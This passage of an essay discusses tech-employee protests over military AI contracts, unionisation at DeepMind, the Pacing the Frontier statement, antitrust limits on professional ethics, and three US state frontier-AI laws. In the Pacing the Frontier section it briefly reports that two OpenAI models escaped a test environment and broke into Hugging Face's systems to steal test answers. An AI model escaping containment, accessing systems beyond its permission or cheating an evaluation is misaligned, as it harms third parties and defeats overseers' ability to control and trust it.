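Companies have become more willing to fire employees who protest. In April 2024 Google fired more than 30 employees who protested against its cloud contract with Israel. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the office was not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", according to Fortune (2024). Google said the protesters had caused physical disruption, but some organisers said not all of those fired had been disruptive.

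Microsoft fired employees who disrupted its fiftieth-anniversary party in April 2025 to protest its work in Israel. The next month, it fired an employee who interrupted a speech by the chief executive. OPB (2025) reported that the company had just acknowledged providing AI services to the Israeli military for the war in Gaza, though Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people there. Police later arrested seven protesters who had occupied the office of Microsoft's president. Two were current employees, and Singh reported for Reuters that Microsoft fired both for "serious breaches of company policies".

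Both companies gave conduct, not opinions, as the reason. This lets an employer leave petition-signers alone and punish more visible protest. American labour law may not help much. It protects employees who act together to improve their pay and working conditions, with or without a union, according to the slides for Princeton University's *Labor battles at Google* (2020). A protest about what a foreign army does with a cloud service does not fit that description well.

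The closest parallel to Maven came in 2026. When the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter, described in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, urging their own companies to resist similar pressure.

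On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Over 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories wrote that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). Sahami's case for engineers' responsibility starts from much the same premise.

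Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The contract says that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use. Liguori complained that management had mainly told staff to trust the leadership to sign good contracts, The Next Web reported.

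The protest was smaller than in 2018, when thousands signed, but giving in to it had also become riskier. Competitors had accepted similar terms, and the treatment of Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that refused. OpenAI's experience suggests that employees do better with allies. Its Pentagon deal led to dissent among employees, at least one senior resignation and a customer boycott. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. It is hard to tell how much of that was due to employees rather than customers.

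At DeepMind in Britain, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members backed a bid to unionize, Beatrice Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). They want the right to refuse work, and they want Google to restore its old weapons pledge and create an independent ethics body. Talks failed, and on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes in Britain, for a ballot covering about 1,000 staff. A union official said Google had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

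A new act has made organising somewhat easier by giving unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google has since agreed to let another union recruit in its UK offices, as Stan reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026). But Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's lawyers consider holiday pay and hours proper subjects for bargaining, but not the company's choice of contracts. If the lawyers are right, staff could win the ballot and still be unable to negotiate over the contracts that made them want a union.

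### Who is still hard to replace

Weinstein made his argument about talent in 2021. The labour market has since worsened for many engineers, and workers who fear losing their jobs are in a poor position to threaten to leave. In July 2026, 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Meta had already sent layoff notices to 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff.

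The argument still applies to a smaller group. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers. Even those researchers did not stop the Pentagon deal. But so far they have used letters and individual resignations, and nobody knows what a strike would do.

Automation could shrink this group too. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. When a machine can do a task, an engineer's refusal to do it has little effect on the company. Some DeepMind organisers conclude that they should unionise now, before companies can say that researchers are also replaceable. Liguori replies that systems such as Gemini and Claude need people to maintain them continuously, so their makers could not withstand a strike. That is probably true for the moment, but the companies are trying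 to automate this work too.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support international work on tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" this kind of research. The statement had 1,171 signatures, and the count had risen to 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026).

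The statement came after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the start-up whose approach to ethics Sahami had praised, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

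They turned to government because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does worse because neither can trust the other to cooperate. Employee pressure on a single company cannot fix this, even if the employees' skills are scarce. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

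Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the letter, and OpenAI endorsed its aim in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing was therefore much safer than occupying an executive's office. The signatures are evidence that many AI researchers want outside rules, but weaker evidence that they can make an employer do something it opposes.

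### Unelected employees

Sahami's warning about small groups applies to 600 Google employees as well as to Google's executives, because nobody elected either group. The objection is especially strong in the military cases, because the Pentagon answers to an elected government, and staff who block a lawful contract are overruling that government. These employees are also not a cross-section of the public, a point Weinstein makes about the people who build technology.

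Meredith Whittaker, an organiser of the 2018 walkout, said in Fortune that she saw few other structures "checking tech power". That justifies employee pressure as a stopgap where the law has not caught up. For instance, legal experts say that American agencies may lawfully buy people's data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. But legislators sometimes leave a gap in the law on purpose, and employees have no special authority to decide which gaps are mistakes.

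A better reply is that people who withhold their own labour are not deciding for anyone else, since the government can find other suppliers. This argument works well for individual refusal and resignation, but less well for a coordinated strike by some of the few people able to build the most advanced systems, because their refusal would come close to a veto.

DeepMind argued that unions are undemocratic, and Steinhorn answers that they exist to negotiate for however many people take part. A ballot would give the union a mandate from the staff, but the public would still have no vote on what the company builds. Disclosure is easier to defend on Sahami's terms. Haugen gave voters' representatives information that Facebook had withheld, without taking any decision away from voters.

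## Where professional ethics ends and law begins

Sahami wants engineers to do more than the law requires, but he doesn't want society to depend on their doing so. He distinguished ethics from compliance for The Innovator while discussing the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. He said the act would make companies tell people when an AI system had made a decision about them, what information it had used and how to challenge the decision. A company could tell a rejected job applicant all of this and still be using a model that measures the wrong thing, which only someone who cared about the result as well as the notice would fix.

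He is equally clear that such people are not enough. On the Nonprofit Quarterly podcast, he said that nobody can count on technology companies to make the right choices or regulate themselves. He reconciles the two views by comparing technology to driving.

### Rules of the road

Road accidents kill about a million people worldwide every year. Sahami observes that telling people who find driving dangerous to stop wouldn't solve this, because driving is too useful. Instead there are traffic lights, speed bumps and rules, and drivers still have to take care. He told College Board that users of technology, by contrast, are mostly left with a choice like accepting Facebook's terms or deleting Facebook. Deleting it doesn't solve the problem, he told Stanford News, because people who avoid social media still live with the effects of the misinformation that everyone else sees.

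Sahami compares regulating technology to regulating roads. In his analogy, privacy rules and laws that open algorithms to inspection are the lanes and stoplights. People would still choose their own apps, much as drivers choose where to go.

Sahami does not think companies can write these rules, because knowing how to build a product is different from knowing what is good for society. He says most parents think their children spend far too long on YouTube, while the company tries to increase viewing time to earn more advertising revenue. YouTube's engineers know more about online video than parents do, but that doesn't make them good judges of how much a child should watch.

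The comparison with traffic law makes the problem look a little easier than it is, though. Nearly all drivers want to get home alive, so they can agree on most traffic rules, but people disagree a great deal about how much abuse to tolerate for the sake of free speech. Weinstein answers that democracy exists to referee such disagreements and was never designed to find the best outcome. Traffic law also binds the driver personally, whereas the rules Sahami describes bind companies.

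### Encryption and child protection

Sahami's example of a conflict for the political system to resolve is the one between private communication and catching people who exploit children. Reich told Stanford HAI in September 2021 that the designers of encrypted messengers could build in safety as a competing value. He mentioned that Apple had recently decided to scan photographs people uploaded to iCloud, its storage service, for child sexual abuse.

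Apple's plan helps show which parts of the problem are technical. An iPhone would have computed a digital fingerprint of each photograph before uploading it. The system would have compared the fingerprint with those of known abuse images from child-safety organisations, and Apple's staff would have reviewed an account only after about thirty matches. Security researchers objected that a government could order Apple to search for other kinds of pictures. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

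Engineers can measure how often such a system flags an innocent photograph and test whether offenders could fool it. They can also show that the fingerprints don't reveal what the original pictures showed, so the same software would work just as well for detecting political cartoons. They can report that nobody has found a way to give police access to encrypted messages that criminals could not also exploit. Speaking to Stanford News in 2024, Sahami warned about well-meant policies whose details don't fit how the technology works. A law demanding perfectly secure police access would be an example.

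Engineers cannot determine by measurement whether catching some offenders justifies searching the photographs of millions of people whom nobody suspects, which crimes are serious enough, how many false accusations are acceptable, or whether a judge should have to approve each search. A legislature can answer these questions for everyone and make the answers binding. Apple promised to refuse requests to search for anything other than images of child abuse, but a company can drop a promise, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. If a statute set the same limit, courts could enforce it.

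A later legislature could also remove the limit. This is the best argument against leaving the matter to politics, because the researchers feared governments at least as much as they feared Apple. People who distrust governments more than companies have a good reason to prefer encryption that no future law can easily undo. Sahami can reply, correctly, that an engineer who builds it has still decided the question for everyone else. But that doesn't show the engineer decided wrongly, and Sahami would need to say more about undemocratic countries.

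Engineers have some duties that don't require a vote or depend on how this dispute ends. For example, Sahami says that an app's privacy settings should not be "buried five screens down", and that the app should explain the choices in terms people understand.

### Whether lawmakers can keep up

According to the Kirkus reviewer, *System Error* recounts a thought experiment in which Silicon Valley leaders designed an ideal society. One of them wanted a benevolent technocrat in charge because "Democracy is too slow, and it holds science back." One can think law is too slow without sharing this contempt for voters. Sahami accepts that technology moves faster than regulation, and Weinstein concedes that governments often won't know what is coming until it appears. An engineer may see a fault in a prototype, while it is still cheap to fix, years before any legislator has heard of the product. By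 the time a law arrives, millions of people may depend on the faulty design. Sahami also told The Innovator that some large companies had pulled back from facial recognition because of social concerns and the risk to their reputations. Together, these points make a serious case for relying mainly on professional norms.

This seems right about timing, but it is less convincing as a reason to prefer norms over law in general, because professions are slow too. ACM went 26 years between revisions of its code of ethics, while California had a law on advanced AI in force about three years after ChatGPT's release.

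The complaint that lawmakers don't understand technology is partly about budgets. Weinstein argued at the Computer History Museum that the federal government chose to run down its own technical expertise and now relies on lobbyists to supply experts. He wants to bring technologists into government, and to have state and local governments try out rules before a technology spreads everywhere. Sahami has suggested that companies could place AI models in escrow, where researchers could examine them without a public release. Proposals like these would make lawmakers better informed but wouldn't help them act much faster.

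### Ethics as a substitute for law

Other critics worry that ethics gives companies an excuse, because those that have published principles and hired an ethics team can tell lawmakers they are already handling the problem. Yet the people who set a technology company's ethics practices face ideological obstacles, according to Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020). Marietje Schaake, who later moderated the Computer History Museum discussion of *System Error*, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Is it Time for Tech to Stop Moving Fast and Breaking Things?* that the public needs institutions and policies, not just "stated good intentions".

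Companies' responses to proposed rules support this suspicion. A sympathetic reviewer in Reboot, a newsletter for young technologists, agreed with the book's policy recommendations but thought it played down how ferociously companies resist them. In 2021 Australia proposed to make large platforms pay publishers for news. Google threatened to shut down its search engine there, and Facebook removed Australian news pages. The reviewer concluded that the two companies had weakened the law. Playing down this resistance leaves a gap in the book's case, because a government with good technical advice can still lose to a company that threatens to withdraw a service its citizens use every day.

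The objection is strongest against ethics that a company controls. It has less force against a professional ethic, because a profession could also require engineers to tell legislators the truth about their employer's product. In another Stanford HAI article, Weinstein says technologists should own the problems their tools cause and "not just hide from the threat of regulation".

It is harder to say whether voluntary efforts delay laws in practice, and California offers evidence both ways. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers noted that the major AI developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. They found some of the reporting inconsistent or insufficient, and made the practice compulsory. The voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers a model to copy, but this also meant that much of the law required leading companies to do what they were already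 doing. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

### Speech, innovation and the fallibility of regulators

The harshest review came from the right. Washington Free Beacon's *Reboot Required* complains that Reich, Sahami and Weinstein criticise single-mindedness in technologists but never notice it in regulators. The reviewer's example is Lorena Gonzalez, a California assemblywoman whom the book admires. She pushed to reclassify Uber and Lyft drivers, despite what the review describes as an outcry from many of the gig workers affected. The reviewer thinks the book would replace experts in Silicon Valley with experts in the civil service. DoNotPay also looks different from this perspective, as a tool that helps ordinary people deal with an opaque and often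 infuriating bureaucracy.

An agency that counts the fines it issues can lose sight of its purpose as easily as a company that counts clicks. Regulators are easier to correct, because voters can remove the politicians who oversee an agency, while Facebook's users cannot remove Mark Zuckerberg. However, voters rarely pay attention to any particular agency. The reviewer also says that the book mentions 21 definitions of fairness but advises readers only to consider what fairness means in each social context, which is little help to an engineer who has to choose one.

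The review objects to proposed anti-trolling laws meant to protect journalists from online mobs, and to proposed limits on the spread of posts that fail a fact-check. It argues that in the United States, policing free expression is mostly not the government's role. This is its most damaging criticism, because it exposes a limit to the claim that the political system should settle value conflicts. Constitutional rights exist partly to stop majorities from settling certain conflicts however they like. Sahami can, and probably should, include courts and constitutions in "the political system", but then American legislatures are not permitted to make some of the trade-offs he wants legislatures to make.

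At the Computer History Museum, Weinstein called the claim that regulation slows innovation essentially a rejection of democracy's role. This reply is weaker than it could be, because a person can accept that voters should decide and still warn them that a rule will do more harm than good. He was more persuasive when he proposed starting where agreement already exists, with data privacy, high-stakes algorithms and AI's effects on workers.

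Sahami said at the same event that breaking up Facebook would make misinformation worse, because many smaller companies would be less able to deal with it. He preferred government scrutiny, which he thinks made Microsoft behave more competitively after its antitrust case. Reich, by contrast, told Stanford HAI that antitrust action can help check the concentrated power of large companies.

### When an ethics rule breaks the law

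Antitrust law also restricts what professions and companies can do by themselves. The National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethics rule against competitive bidding, which barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to cut corners, making bridges and buildings less safe.

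In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding without deciding whether such bidding endangered public safety, as the society claimed. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, reflects Congress's judgement that competition benefits the public. A profession may not overrule that judgement because it thinks competition is dangerous in its own field. Anyone who wants an exception has to ask Congress for one. The Court left room for narrower ethical rules, such as one against deceptively low bids.

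Most of what Sahami asks of engineers is compatible with the decision. A duty to test a model honestly or report its error rate doesn't stop anyone competing, and an engineer can still refuse a task as an individual. But an agreement by a whole profession to withhold a service could be illegal. Sharma imagines a professional rule against publishing the most capable AI models. ACM would probably be in legal trouble if it adopted that rule by itself, which is one more reason for her to want a board with authority from Congress.

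AI companies now face a similar question. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders entered an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

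The subscribers' case looks harder to prove than the one against the engineers, whose society had a written rule. Several executives can publicly support the same policy without having made an agreement with each other, and American law generally protects people who jointly ask the government to act, as the employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* did. Still, the risk of a lawsuit could discourage companies from agreeing to slow down. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

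This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely mainly on norms, because a slowdown requires several companies to act together, and the law may not allow that. Sahami argues for regulation because companies' interests differ from society's. The 1978 case provides another reason, since even companies with good intentions may need a statute before they can act on them.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most powerful AI models. Their heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an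 attack with a biological weapon. None of these laws would have applied to Amazon's résumé-screening tool, and none of them address news feeds that make people angrier.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
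| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, though Illinois delays its framework and audit requirements by another year.

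SB 53 gives legal force to a company's own promises, because a company that breaks its published framework can be fined. The company may still weaken the framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No such rule applied when Google dropped its weapons pledge. An engineer who objects to a skipped safety test can now tell a manager that skipping it may be illegal, which is a better argument than quoting ACM's code. The weakness is that the company writes the framework, and a vague one is easier to obey.

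SB 53 also protects employees who report a problem, if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with power to investigate, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

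This special protection would do little for many dissenting employees. Other staff keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, but the special protection excludes contractors and does not cover disclosures to the press. It usually would not cover evidence like Frances Haugen's about harm to social media users. It also would not cover most objections to military contracts, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

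New York's law relies on disclosure to the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive incident reports and requires large developers to fund it. Before operating in the state, large developers must file a statement listing their major owners and contacts for the office.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes furthest in checking compliance, requiring a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given real power to the senior staff responsible for safety. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report. This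 comes close to the independent audits that Sahami and his co-authors wanted in 2021, although they had a much wider range of algorithms in mind. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, so a company could pass with a framework that a good safety engineer would consider inadequate.

The fines are small for businesses of this size. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that meets the threshold, and a company can treat a low fine as a business expense. *System Error* illustrates this danger with the Ford Pinto, a car that could burst into flames when hit from behind. In its account, which Stanford Magazine's *Whose Web Is It Anyway?* (2022) retells, Ford kept selling the car after calculating that lawsuits would cost less than a repair. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that the famous memo behind this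 story concerned a proposed federal rule and didn't estimate Ford's lawsuits. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, and none of the laws gives injured members of the public a new right to sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

The duties in all three laws fall on developers, not on the engineers they employ. The laws mention employees mainly as people who may report a danger, but do not require them to report it. The closest equivalent to a civil engineer's seal is in Illinois, where a lead auditor must sign the audit and certify its results. But the auditor works outside the company and vouches for the audit, not for the safety of the model. An engineer who approves a dangerous release faces no penalty under any of these laws and has no professional licence that could be revoked.
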